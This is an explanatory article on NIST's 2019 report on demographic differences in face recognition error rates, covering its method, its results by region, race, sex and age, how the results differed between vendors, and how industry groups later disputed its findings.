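# Patrick Grother's NIST report on false matches in face recognition by race, sex and age (NISTIR 8280)

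## What NIST tested and how it counted false matches

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that most of the face recognition algorithms they tested wrongly match photos of two different people more often in some demographic groups than in others, often by factors of 10 to more than 100. One accurate algorithm produced 46 false matches per million comparisons between different Polish people of the same sex, and 2,400 per million when the people were Vietnamese.

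The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's laboratory for measurement and technical standards, published the report as NISTIR 8280 in December 2019. Patrick Grother, the lead author, is NIST's lead scientist for biometric standards and testing and has chaired the international standards committee on biometrics since 2018, according to Terrapinn's *Patrick Grother* (2026), a conference speaker biography.

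NIST has run its Face Recognition Vendor Test, a public comparison of algorithms, since 2000. Chuck Romine, then director of NIST's information technology laboratory, described the rules to Congress in January 2020 (Romine, in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*). Any organisation in the world may submit an algorithm at any time, free of charge. NIST supplies no training data, forbids the software to adapt to the test images, and publishes the results under the developer's name. Developers submit prototypes, which may differ from the products they sell.

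NIST has since split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE). Demographic disparities were still present in September, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that new entrants to the database-search tests must now first reach a minimum accuracy at comparing pairs of photos.

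Government agencies asked for the 2019 study. In an April 2020 interview with Biometric Update, *NIST's Patrick Grother on bias, biometrics evolution*, Grother recalled that they wanted to know whether the points raised by Georgetown University, "and less so by MIT", were valid, and how large the effects were. Georgetown's researchers had written about face recognition in policing. Two MIT studies had become standard evidence that face recognition is biased, although neither had tested face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female, and the MIT work found that such software classified Black women poorly.

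Guessing someone's sex and recognising that person are different tasks. A gender classifier sorts one photo into categories its developers built in, while a recognition algorithm compares two photos, usually of people who weren't in its training data. Error rates for one task therefore can't be used as error rates for the other. Grother and colleagues still took the MIT results as a warning that demographic group can matter a great deal to software that processes faces, and that results vary widely between developers.

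*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) later looked for a direct link between the two errors by sorting pairs of different people according to whether Microsoft's software had misjudged the sex of neither, one or both. By its analysis, a gender error does not simply lead to a false match, since pairs with exactly one misjudged photo should have the lowest false match rate, presumably because the software classified one person as a man and the other as a woman.

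### From two photos to a decision

A recognition algorithm first finds the face in each of two photos. A feature extractor, typically a neural network trained on photos labelled by identity, then converts each face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes the person's identity. The algorithm compares the two vectors and produces a similarity score. If the score is at or above a threshold the system's owner set beforehand, the system declares a match.

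Each developer chooses its own scale for the scores, so thresholds can't be compared between algorithms. At the same target error rate, NIST's threshold was about 1.38 for imperial-002 and about 37.8 for an algorithm from the Chinese company Yitu. Imperial-002 is an accurate algorithm from Imperial College London, and most of the report's worked figures come from it.

A false match, or false positive, occurs when photos of two different people score at or above the threshold. A false non-match, or false negative, occurs when two photos of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. The report's main result concerns false matches because false non-match rates usually differed between groups by factors well below 3. False non-match rates in the NIST tests ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, depending on the algorithm.

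The consequences of an error depend on how the system is used. In one-to-one verification, the system checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. A false non-match makes the user try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. In one-to-many identification, the system searches a database of enrolled people for the person in a photo, and a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

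NIST measures false matches in searches with the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate at or above the threshold. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) warns that small rises in the one-to-one false match rate can add appreciably to false positives in searches of large databases. For example, if a system compares a photo with 1,000 enrolled people, and each comparison independently has a 0.00003 chance of a false match, about 3% of searches return a wrong candidate. If the chance is 0.0003 per comparison, about 26% do.

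To measure the one-to-one rate, testers run impostor comparisons, which pair photos of two different people. The false match rate at a threshold T is a simple proportion:

FMR(T) = (number of impostor scores at or above T) ÷ (number of all impostor scores)

To set a threshold, a tester chooses an acceptable false match rate and works back to the score that produces it. Suppose the tester has a million impostor scores and will accept a rate of 0.00003, or 30 per million. The tester sorts the scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the thirtieth score. Unless there are ties, exactly 30 scores are at or above the threshold.

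Grother and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold using 93,070,400 comparisons of mugshots, allowing 2,792 false matches. They then applied the same threshold to photos from immigration applications. Three algorithms, from SIAT, Panasonic and Sensetime, gave high false match rates for nearly all pairs of countries, possibly because their scores are higher for immigration portraits than for mugshots. The differences between groups still followed the common pattern, but the absolute rates for these three algorithms need to be interpreted with care.

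### One threshold for everyone

The vast majority of biometric systems apply the same threshold to all users. A passport gate, for example, uses the same threshold for an older woman from Vietnam as for any other traveller. Grother and colleagues therefore kept the threshold the same for every group and measured how the false match rate varied.

Grother and colleagues complained that most academic studies do the reverse and set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose two groups have false match rates of 0.00003 and 0.003 at a common threshold. If a researcher sets each group's threshold so that both rates are 0.00003, the hundredfold gap disappears. Only false non-match rates remain to compare, and the second group's is too high because it was measured at a stricter threshold than a real system would use. They advised readers to discount an earlier study by El Khiyari and colleagues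 partly for this reason.

*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) describes an algorithm that separated same-person scores from impostor scores about equally well for African-American and Caucasian faces. The distance between the two averages, in units of the scores' spread, was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for Caucasians. But the African-American impostor scores were higher overall, so a given threshold would generally produce more false matches in that group. The usual accuracy curves plot one error rate against the other and leave out the threshold, so they don't show this shift.

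In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), African-American men had the widest separation between same-person and different-person scores, ahead of Caucasian men, African-American women and Caucasian women. If the threshold were tailored to each group, which systems in use typically don't do, African-American men would have the fewest false non-matches at a given false match rate.

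### The photographs and their labels

The study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and 189 algorithms from 99 developers, which NIST called a majority of the industry. The one-to-one false match tests across countries used 126 of the algorithms. Grother and colleagues reported each algorithm separately, in more than 1,200 pages of charts. Grother told Biometric Update, "The average is not a meaningful number," and the team did not average across algorithms because the owner of a face recognition system typically runs only one.

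All the photos came from working government databases, in four sets:

- **Mugshots**, which US police took at routine bookings between 2002 and 2017.
- **Application photos** of people seeking immigration benefits. Officials took these in an interview setting, with dedicated cameras and lighting.
- **Visa photos** from more than 100 countries, covering all ages down to infants. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), in its annex on this set, notes that a substantial number are photographs of paper prints.
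- **Border crossing photos** of travellers entering the United States, which are of lower quality because officers have little time and no control over the surroundings.

The researchers measured one-to-one false matches on the mugshots, application photos and visa photos, and used the border photos to study false non-matches. Comparisons between world regions rely mostly on the application photos, which are sharp, frontal and set against a white background. Their quality is an advantage because blur can raise false match rates.

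The demographic labels are less reliable than the photos. Only the mugshots have race labels, which are police codes. Code W, for white, also covers Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban and Central or South American people "regardless of race", and code A groups Chinese, Indian and Samoan people together. NIST could not tell whether people reported their own sex or the booking officer filled it in. The groups are also very uneven in size, with about 60% of the images labelled white, 33% Black, 1.1% Asian and 0.7% American Indian.

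The report uses country of birth as a proxy for race in the application photos. The researchers chose 24 countries with many photographs and relatively little long-distance immigration, and grouped them into seven regions. NIST concedes that the proxy works better for Japan than for Mexico, and that one country can include many ethnic groups. Vietnam, for example, has at least 50 besides the Kinh majority. NIST could also have drawn the regions differently, for instance by placing Iran and Iraq outside South Asia. The error rates are still valid for people born in a given country, and border agencies can use them that way, but it is uncertain how far they apply to race.

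### Random pairs and matched pairs

An impostor comparison uses images of two different people. Testers have traditionally paired people at random or compared everyone with everyone. Grother and colleagues tested how the choice of pairs affects the result.

NIST compared 442,019 application photos with 441,517 others, with no person in both sets, which gave 195 billion impostor scores per algorithm. It calculated false match rates for every combination of two sexes, five age groups and 24 countries, and averaged the rates under eight pairing rules. The rules ranged from allowing any two people to be paired to allowing only demographically matched pairs, here people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

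With the imperial-002 algorithm, the average false match rate rose as the people being compared became more alike. For every country, pairing people by sex, age and country raised the rate more than tenfold over random pairing. For people born in Vietnam, it rose from about 160 to about 4,700 false matches per million comparisons. An earlier test for the US Department of Homeland Security, cited in the report, found a hundredfold rise when it paired people by age, sex and race.

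If all the groups were the same size, only one random pair in 240 would agree on sex, age group and country. The other 239 would differ in at least one of them, and such pairs are mostly easier to tell apart, so including them lowers the false match rate.

Someone who wants to travel on a stolen passport will look for one whose owner is of the same sex and about the same age and ethnicity. A developer who tests on random pairs can therefore truthfully report 30 false matches per million, yet sell a system that falsely matches such impostors far more often. Grother and his colleagues think the practice of pairing people at random came from fingerprint testing, where the fine ridge details have no clear genetic influence and it matters less who is compared with whom. NIST now reports results for demographically matched pairs, and Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade pairs only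 people of the same sex in the tests it sponsors. Stricter pairing pushes the threshold up, and more genuine users then fail to match their own photos.

### What the study left out

Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the differences they measured. They did not retrain any algorithms or build a statistical model of causes. They also did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because estimating skin tone from a photo requires another algorithm, which may have demographic errors of its own.

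NIST also did not study how cameras interact with their subjects, and it used no images from the internet or from video surveillance. Critics had already objected that NIST's tests on well-made portraits do not carry over to everyday conditions. NIST answered that false matches were elevated in some groups even in high-quality images. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the whole effect on bad photography, but it does not tell us how large the gaps are in surveillance footage.

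The study also did not test human reviewers, which is a serious omission for police work. Investigators often set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the person is in the database. The false positive identification rate is then 100% for every group, so differences between groups in the algorithm's false positive rate no longer matter. The error that matters is the reviewer picking the wrong face from the 50. Research cited in the report found that people often do this task poorly, and that their accuracy depends on their own sex and race as well as those of the faces they review.

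## False match rates by region of birth, race, sex and age

### Region of birth

To compare false match rates by region of birth, NIST used application photos of 696,288 people from 24 countries, according to *False match rates with matched demographics using application images* (2019), an annex to the main report.

Imperial-002's 46 false matches per million for Polish people and 2,400 for Vietnamese people, a ratio of about 50, came from pairs of any age. To take age out of the comparison, Grother and colleagues then looked only at men aged 35 to 50, the largest age group, and separately at women of those ages. Their charts give each rate as a base-10 logarithm, so −4 stands for 0.0001 and each whole step up is a factor of ten. Converted into false matches per million comparisons between people from the same country, the imperial-002 values for nine of the countries are:

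| Country of birth | Men, 35–50 | Women, 35–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 34 | 76 |
| India | 260 | 760 |
| Kenya | 400 | 1,300 |
| Ghana | 620 | 2,000 |
| Mexico | 710 | 1,100 |
| China | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Ethiopia | 1,300 | 4,200 |
| Vietnam | 1,500 | 5,400 |
| Somalia | 6,800 | 49,000 |

The false match rate for Polish men was close to the target of 30 per million that NIST had set on mugshots. Many other algorithms also stayed near the target for Eastern Europeans, including algorithms from China, Western Europe and the United States. Rates within East Africa were often about 100 times the target, and rates within West Africa were 10 to 100 times the target. Most algorithms also had high rates for East Asians, but some developed in China did not. With imperial-002, Chinese and Vietnamese pairs produced more false matches than Ghanaian pairs.

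People from different countries can also resemble each other enough to cause false matches. Ghana and Nigeria share no border, but imperial-002 falsely matched Ghanaian men with Nigerian men about 420 times per million, not far below the rate among Ghanaians. The rate was about 210 per million between Ghanaian and Haitian men, 130 between Ghanaian and Kenyan men, 11 between Ghanaian and Ethiopian men, and at most one between Ghanaian and Polish men. East Asia often split into a northern and a southern block. Korean men were falsely matched with Vietnamese men about 210 times per million, compared with more than 1,000 within either country. An impostor would therefore often have a raised chance of success using a stolen passport from another country in the same region.

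### The Somali result

Almost every algorithm had its highest false match rate on Somali faces. Grother and colleagues suspected that a small sample or mislabelled data caused this, but rejected both explanations.

The rate for Somali men comes from 1,733,116 comparisons of 2,632 photos of 1,974 men. At imperial-002's rate, these comparisons produce about 11,700 false matches. The comparisons are not independent, since each photo appears in roughly 1,300 of them, but chance is still unlikely to explain a rate 200 times the Polish one.

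Mislabelling would mean that some men were in the database under two identities, so NIST would have counted correct matches between their photos as false. Grother and colleagues replied that Somali men also matched Ethiopian men very often, more than 1,000 times per million with imperial-002, and that duplicate identities were unlikely to run across a national border. The average similarity score between Somali faces was also very high with every algorithm, whereas a few duplicates would mostly add a few extreme scores. The arithmetic also supports them, because duplicates could account for 11,700 false matches only if each photo was compared with an average of about nine photos of the same man under other identities.

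Headdresses may partly explain the rate for Somali women, about one false match in 20 comparisons. In a substantial majority of their photos, a headdress covers the hair and ears, leaving only the face visible. Somali men almost never wear headwear in the photos, so it can't explain the men's rate. NIST called for further work.

### How the gap reaches a factor of 100

Sex and region can combine to produce a very large gap in false match rates. Grother and colleagues plotted each algorithm's false match rate for Eastern European women against its rate for West African women. A cluster of algorithms has rates near 0.00012 for the Eastern European women and 0.003 for the West African women. The target was 0.00003, and many algorithms gave about that rate for Eastern European men.

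In a million comparisons within each group, such an algorithm would wrongly match about 30 pairs of Eastern European men, 120 pairs of Eastern European women and 3,000 pairs of West African women. The hundredfold gap between the first group and the last is a factor of 4 for sex times a factor of 25 for region:

3,000 ÷ 30 = (120 ÷ 30) × (3,000 ÷ 120) = 4 × 25 = 100

With imperial-002, the false match rate for Ghanaian women is about 59 times the rate for Polish men. This ratio is 2.2 for sex times 26 for region if sex is compared among Poles and region among women. It is 3.2 for sex times 18 for region if sex is compared among Ghanaians and region among men. A figure for "the effect of sex" therefore means little unless the report also gives the group in which it was measured.

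Grother and colleagues compared a hundredfold rise in the false match rate to using a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs and only 100 two-digit ones, so a single random guess is 100 times more likely to succeed. The comparison illustrates only the ratio, not the actual odds. At 30 false matches per million, an impostor from the same group gets through about once in 33,000 attempts, which is safer than a four-digit PIN. At 3,000 per million, it is about once in 333, between a two-digit and a three-digit PIN. The number of strangers who get in also depends on how many try, which is almost none at some entrances.

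### Race in US mugshots

To compare false match rates by race, NIST used mugshots from the United States and grouped people by sex and by the race police had recorded (American Indian, Asian, Black or white). Each of 126 algorithms made 3 million comparisons within each of the eight groups. NIST set the threshold so that white men had a false match rate of 0.0001, or 100 per million. This target rate is higher than the one in the test by country, so the absolute rates from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

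American Indians had the highest false match rates. With the algorithm imperial-002, the rate was 6,800 per million comparisons for American Indian women and about 4,700 per million for American Indian men, which are 68 and 47 times the rate for white men. Asian and Black women had rates of about 1,000 per million, roughly ten times the rate for white men. The order of the other groups varied with sex and algorithm.

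According to NIST's *Description and examples of images and metadata* (2019), American Indian women were only about 0.2% of the people in the mugshot collection and American Indian men about 0.4%. But a rate of 6,800 per million still means about 20,000 false matches in 3 million comparisons. Grother and colleagues also considered duplicate identities here and thought them unlikely, because fingerprints back up the identities in this database. They did not know why the rates were so high.

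The people in each pair had the same sex and race label but not necessarily the same age, because the collection has too few older people, as NIST explained in *Error tradeoff characteristics with United States mugshots* (2019). Age-matched pairs would probably have given higher rates.

The broad labels probably also hide some of the gap. For example, comparing a Chinese man with an Indian man counts as a same-race comparison. In the test by country, imperial-002 falsely matched Chinese men with Indian men about 3 times per million comparisons, against 1,000 times for two Chinese men. Including such mixed pairs lowers the average, so the mugshot figure for Asians may well understate the risk for two people of Chinese descent.

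### Sex

Grother and colleagues found false match rates 2 to 5 times higher in women than in men. The ratio varied by algorithm, country and age group, but the difference appeared with most algorithms and in most of the photo collections. Among the nine countries in the table above, the ratio is usually about 3, but it is 1.5 for Mexico and 7 for Somalia.

The gap between women and men was smaller in mugshots. Among American Indians, the group with the highest rates, women's false match rate with imperial-002 was about 1.4 times men's. Sex generally made less difference than race or region, but for women from high-rate regions, the effects of sex and region multiplied.

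### Age

Age changes the picture again, and it affects women and men differently. The values below are false matches per million for imperial-002, from comparisons of application photos within one country, sex and age group:

| Age group | Polish men | Polish women | Chinese men | Chinese women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–20 | 100 | 79 | 3,000 | 2,300 |
| 20–35 | 31 | 43 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| 35–50 | 34 | 76 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
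| 50–65 | 60 | 280 | 2,100 | 11,000 |
| Over 65 | 91 | 950 | 5,400 | 34,000 |

In most countries, women over 65 had the highest false match rates of any age group. Their rate was 22 times that of women aged 20 to 35 in Poland and 27 times in China. For men, the rate rose about threefold between the same age groups in Poland and fivefold in China. Among people over 65, the rate for women was therefore about 10 times the rate for men in Poland and 6 times in China, a wider gap than usual. Among 12- to 20-year-olds, males had slightly higher rates than females in both countries.

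The Security Industry Association, in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, warned that some of NIST's results look large only in relative terms, and that outside Somalia nearly all country-to-country comparisons gave false match rates below 1%. Absolute rates do matter, and every country except Somalia in the table of 35- to 50-year-olds is below 1%. But with imperial-002, women over 65 had rates above 1% in 14 of the 24 countries. A limit of 1% is also high for a system with a target of 0.003%, since it allows more than 300 times as many false matches.

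False match rates were almost always lower between people from different age groups than between people from the same age group. Comparisons between a man and a woman also usually gave very low rates, but the rates were well above the target among the youngest and oldest people.

The application photos included nobody under 12, so the researchers turned to a smaller set of visa photos for children. They set imperial-002's threshold to give 100 false matches per million over random pairs of all ages. They then compared people of the same sex, region and age group, with these approximate results:

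- ages 0 to 4: 25,000 per million;
- ages 4 to 10: 13,000;
- ages 10 to 16: 4,000;
- ages 20 to 24: 630, the lowest rate;
- around age 30: 1,000;
- over 72: 10,000.

Two different small children of the same sex and region matched about once in 40 comparisons. Even when the researchers ignored sex and region, children under 4 matched one another about 10,000 times per million comparisons, a hundred times the overall average. These results pool all countries, so they don't show any regional differences within an age group. Michalski and colleagues earlier found a similar pattern in children with one commercial algorithm.

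### False non-matches

Differences in false non-match rates were smaller, usually below a factor of 3, and did not always affect the same groups. In the mugshots, the 52 most accurate algorithms failed least often on Black people and more often on Asian and American Indian people. The best of them missed fewer than 0.5% of same-person pairs, even at a threshold that allowed only 10 false matches per million.

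Some gaps were larger. At an even stricter threshold, imperial-002 missed 1.70% of same-person pairs for American Indian women, 1.43% for Asian women, 0.77% for white women and 0.36% for Black women. The rates for men were 1.21% for American Indians, 0.62% for whites, 0.51% for Asians and 0.21% for Blacks. The highest rate was about five times the lowest among women and nearly six times the lowest among men.

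Black women in the mugshots had more false matches than white women but fewer false non-matches. At a common threshold, an algorithm would produce this pattern if it gave one group higher similarity scores, both for photos of the same person and for photos of different people. This does not explain the results for American Indians, who had the highest rates of both errors with imperial-002. Grother and colleagues also warned that the false non-match result might be unrelated to race, because faces change with time and the interval between a person's two mugshots may differ between groups.

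Pairs of application photos gave so few false non-matches that differences between groups were hard to measure. When NIST compared application photos with the poorer photos from border crossings, false non-match rates rose, and people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. With the more accurate algorithms, rates differed between countries by only a factor of two or three. The visionlabs-007 algorithm's rate was below 1% for every group except Liberian and Somali women under 45, for whom it was below 1.4%. Women usually had higher rates than men, but in Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica men had higher rates.

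The researchers looked through the border photos and saw that dark-skinned travellers were underexposed, often because of bright light behind them. They did not see this in the mugshots, which police take under more controlled conditions. But they had not measured brightness or contrast. They also noted that height could contribute, since the border cameras are at a fixed height and a very tall traveller may have ceiling lights in the background.

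## How the differences varied between algorithms, in 2019 and since

In NIST's press release for the report, Grother warned that it is "usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms". Grother and colleagues compared averaging error rates over algorithms to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Most figures in the previous section come from one algorithm, imperial-002, and some other developers' algorithms gave very different results.

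### Where the software was developed

Grother and colleagues named seven Chinese developers whose algorithms had false match rates on East Asian faces that were much lower than usual: Yitu, Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya, X-Laboratory and Shanghai University's film academy. Tencent's algorithm showed the same effect, but less strongly for South-East Asians. Star Hybrid's showed it only in comparisons involving Chinese people.

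Algorithms from other Chinese developers had the usual high false match rates across East Asia. These developers include Alphaface, Deepglint and Sensetime, which make some of the more accurate algorithms. The report contradicts itself on Alphaface, because a footnote lists it with the low-rate algorithms. The same footnote includes the Japanese company Toshiba, so the low rates may not be confined to Chinese developers.

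Yitu-003 is one of the most accurate algorithms in the study. The table compares it with imperial-002 on application photos of men aged 35 to 50, in false matches per million comparisons within each country:

| Country of birth | imperial-002 | yitu-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 34 | 32 |
| China | 1,000 | 30 |
| Japan | 890 | 140 |
| Vietnam | 1,500 | 110 |
| India | 260 | 45 |
| Ghana | 620 | 190 |
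| Kenya | 400 | 140 |
| Ethiopia | 1,300 | 630 |
| Somalia | 6,800 | 2,500 |

The algorithm yitu-003 falsely matched pairs of Chinese men no more often than pairs of Polish men. Grother and colleagues called it proof that higher rates in East Asia and West Africa are not universal. Their chart supports this for China, but less well elsewhere. The algorithm falsely matched Ghanaian men about six times as often as Polish men, Japanese men about four times as often, and Somali men nearly 80 times as often.

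The results were similar for the US mugshots. At a threshold that allowed 100 false matches per million for white men, yitu-003 gave about 300 for Asian and Black women, compared with about 1,000 for imperial-002. But yitu-003 gave about 2,500 for American Indians of either sex.

High false match rates on East Asian faces are therefore not inevitable, but what Yitu did differently is less clear. The company said at a meeting in London in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photos of Chinese nationals, but it didn't say whether that was all of its data. Having so many Chinese faces could explain the Chinese result, but it doesn't obviously explain why the rate for Indian men came close to the target, or why Sensetime and Deepglint did not get the same benefit in East Asia.

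The study included a few algorithms that NIST understood to come from India and Bangladesh, and neither Lookman's nor Tiger IT's brought false match rates on South Asian faces down to the target. This also counts against the idea that local data solves the problem. It doesn't rule out training data as the cause, though, because a developer's location is only a rough guide to its data and we don't know what faces these companies trained on. Developers also differ in network design and training method.

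Grother and colleagues concluded that training data "or perhaps some other factor intrinsic to the development" can reduce particular gaps, and they recommended research into more diverse data. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's web page of current results, lists under-representation in training data as something that can raise a group's scores. NIST did not isolate the effect of training data, which would require training the same software on different sets of faces and comparing the results.

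### Searches of a database

The 2019 report was the first to measure demographic differences in one-to-many searches. Grother and colleagues built three databases from US mugshots of people aged 20 to 40:

- 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women;
- 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women;
- 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men.

The researchers searched each database with photos of people who were in it, taken in a different year but no more than five years later. They also searched it with photos of people who were not in it, using equal numbers from each group. For each algorithm, they set four thresholds that gave white men a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.03%, 0.3%, 3% and 30%, and applied the same thresholds to everyone.

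At a given threshold, searches for Black women commonly produced about ten times as many false positives as searches for Black men, though the gap varied by algorithm. Rates of missed matches differed much less between groups. Most algorithms missed matches for Black men slightly less often than for white men, by well under a factor of two, and for women more often than for men. The correct photo was also less likely to rank first in searches for Black women than in searches for white women. Grother and colleagues suggested that photos of other Black women may sometimes score higher than the correct one.

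Some search algorithms simply compare the photo with everyone in the database and sort the scores. For these, the one-to-one gaps carry over, and a large database demands a very low false match rate. The report gives a first-order formula:

FMR = FPIR ÷ N

where N is the number of people in the database. If an operator will accept a false positive in 1% of searches of a million people, the false match rate per comparison has to be about one in 100 million. Such rates are hard to reach because databases contain twins and siblings. When the researchers raised the threshold of one algorithm, imperial-000, until only 1 search in 10,000 gave a false positive, it missed about half the people who were in the database.

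Grother and colleagues could not detect differences in false positives between groups in some other search algorithms, including ones from the French company Idemia. They also singled out NEC-3, on many measures the most accurate algorithm NIST had evaluated, and listed Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks as having stable false positive rates. In a separate test with databases of 1.6 million and 12 million people, idemia-5 gave wrong candidates similar scores whether the person searched for was Asian, Black or white, male or female. With ntechlab-6, from the Russian company NTechLab, the scores for wrong candidates clearly differed between these groups.

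The report calls the database a "resource" for reducing demographic effects, but doesn't explain how an algorithm would use it. An algorithm could compare the best score with the other scores in the same search. Suppose the wrong candidates average 0.60 in a search for one woman and 0.50 in a search for a man, and the best candidate scores 0.75 in both. A fixed threshold of 0.70 accepts both candidates, even though the woman's is only 0.15 above the average and the man's is 0.25 above. Rescaling the scores to account for this difference could cancel a shift that affects a whole group. A one-to-one system can't make this comparison because it has only two photos.

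Indirect evidence suggests that these algorithms do something like this. Their false positive rates hardly changed with the size of the database, whereas a plain search of ten times as many people should give roughly ten times as many false positives. Training may also have contributed. Grother and colleagues wrote that Idemia had publicly described its method, citing a 2018 source that they also cite for the idea of reducing gaps between groups by altering the cost function, the quantity an algorithm minimises during training.

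Algorithms with more even false positive rates were not always more accurate. When the researchers set no threshold, idemia-4 failed to list the right person in roughly 0.5% to 2% of searches, compared with roughly 0.2% to 0.5% for imperial-000, which was submitted 14 months later. NEC-3 had both high accuracy and even false positive rates. But the finding that differences were "undetectable" applies only to the groups NIST tested. The searches that measured error rates covered Black and white Americans aged 20 to 40. They left out American Indians and older women, who had some of the highest false match rates in the one-to-one tests.

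### The industry's reading

Two organisations soon argued that the press had misread the report. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued that the best algorithms are "neither racist nor sexist". The Security Industry Association, a trade body for security technology companies, wrote that the most accurate technologies showed "undetectable" differences between groups.

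The Security Industry Association also quoted NIST as finding that, "To the extent there are demographic differentials, they are much smaller". The association left out the part of the sentence that says what they are smaller than. The quotation comes from the report's section on false negatives, where Grother and colleagues compared false non-match rates with the errors of gender classifiers, two of which had misjudged the sex of Black women almost 35% of the time. The passage is not about false matches, for which the report found much larger differentials.

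ITIF's use of the word "undetectable" has a similar problem. Grother and colleagues used it for differences in false positives in some one-to-many algorithms. ITIF used it under a heading about "the most accurate identification algorithms" and analysed ten of them, chosen for their low rates of missed matches. Only two of the ten, both from NEC, come from the six developers NIST singled out for even false positive rates. Another of the ten, ntechlab-6, is the algorithm NIST used to illustrate uneven scores.

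For one-to-one verification, ITIF looked at 17 leading algorithms. When the false match rate for white men was 0.01%, more than half had rates of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. This comparison leaves out the groups with the largest gaps. Imperial-002, one of the 17, had a rate of about 0.1% for Asian and Black women and 0.68% for American Indian women. ITIF acknowledged that most of the algorithms NIST tested generally performed better on men and on people with lighter skin.

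The argument that false match rates were low in absolute terms is stronger. ITIF cited a Camvi algorithm that, at one threshold, falsely matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but only a little more than once in 10,000 comparisons. According to the Security Industry Association, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any race or sex in the mugshots.

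The association also pointed out that many databases are small, such as the 250 passengers on a flight, which limits false positives. But the gap can still matter in a database that small. If a system compared a Black woman with 250 other Black women, and each comparison independently had a 0.1% chance of a false match (about imperial-002's rate in the mugshot test), it would return a wrong candidate about 22% of the time. For a white man compared with 250 other white men at 0.01%, the figure is about 2.5%. These are not estimates for an actual airport, because real passenger lists are mixed and operators usually set stricter thresholds for searches.

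Accuracy figures can also hide a gap between groups. Biometric Update's *SIA blasts misrepresentation of facial recognition studies* reported that, among the top 20 algorithms, the worst demographic group was 99.7% to 99.8% as accurate as the best. Suppose one group has 30 false matches per million impostor comparisons and another has 3,000. The system is right in 99.997% of these comparisons for the first group and 99.7% for the second. The second figure is about 99.7% of the first, although false matches are 100 times as common. Grother and colleagues reported error rates rather than success rates because readers tend to overlook differences between numbers close to 100%.

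The same Biometric Update article claimed that real passport fraud in the Somali samples accounted for a significant part of the differences. Fraud in those samples would not explain the high rates for Vietnamese or Ghanaian people, or for American Indians, whose photos came from a separate police database. Another Biometric Update article, *Facial recognition NIST fake news or old views*, attributed the hundredfold gap to the worst algorithms. But imperial-002, one of the more accurate algorithms, had a 68-fold gap between American Indian women and white men and a roughly 200-fold gap between Somali and Polish men.

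Baker (2022) argued on the website Lawfare that disparities blamed on bias largely result from a couple of technical issues. Bad lighting and badly aimed cameras raise false non-match rates in some groups, but NIST states that false positive differences occur even when image quality is good.

Critics of the technology have also claimed more than the report shows. Privacy SOS, a privacy campaign site, wrote that using the algorithms on surveillance footage would only worsen the disparities. That may be true, but NIST didn't test any surveillance footage. Grother told Biometric Update soon after publication that some of the media were overgeneralising the results.

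### Measuring the gaps since 2019

NIST had given developers demographic results since 2017, hoping they would reduce the gaps between groups. Grother and colleagues conceded that the tests mainly gave developers an incentive to lower overall false negative rates, and they planned to start reporting results in a way that also rewarded equal false positive rates across groups. This required summarising dozens of error rates in a single number.

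In July 2022, NIST published a draft on measures for summarizing these differences, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NIST Interagency Report 8429). Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that bias had decreased as developers worked on it, but that the size of the decrease was hard to measure. Two of the measures later became mandatory in an international standard for demographic testing, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean more even error rates. The other divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates.

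As an example of the second measure, take imperial-002's rates for people aged 35 to 50 in four groups: 34 false matches per million for Polish men, 76 for Polish women, 620 for Ghanaian men and 2,000 for Ghanaian women. The geometric mean is the fourth root of their product:

(34 × 76 × 620 × 2,000)^(1/4) ≈ 238

2,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 8.4

The worst rate is therefore 8.4 times the geometric mean and 59 times the best rate. It is only 2.9 times the ordinary average, 683, because the worst group pulls up that average. With four groups, the worst rate can never be more than 4 times the ordinary average, however large the gap between groups.

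Neither the Gini coefficient nor the ratio to the geometric mean depends on the overall level of error. If a new version of imperial-002 made a tenth as many false matches in all four groups, the ratio would still be 8.4, although the rate for Ghanaian women would fall from 2,000 false matches per million to 200. The ratio is also undefined when a group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero. Howard (2022), in a presentation on the draft standard, listed this second problem as an open question.

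NIST now publishes a table of false match rates for one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, it gives the lowest and highest rates among 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It also gives the ratio between those two rates, and ratios comparing women with men, people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35, and people born in East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with people born in Eastern Europe. Buyers can check the gap and the absolute rates for the algorithm they are considering.

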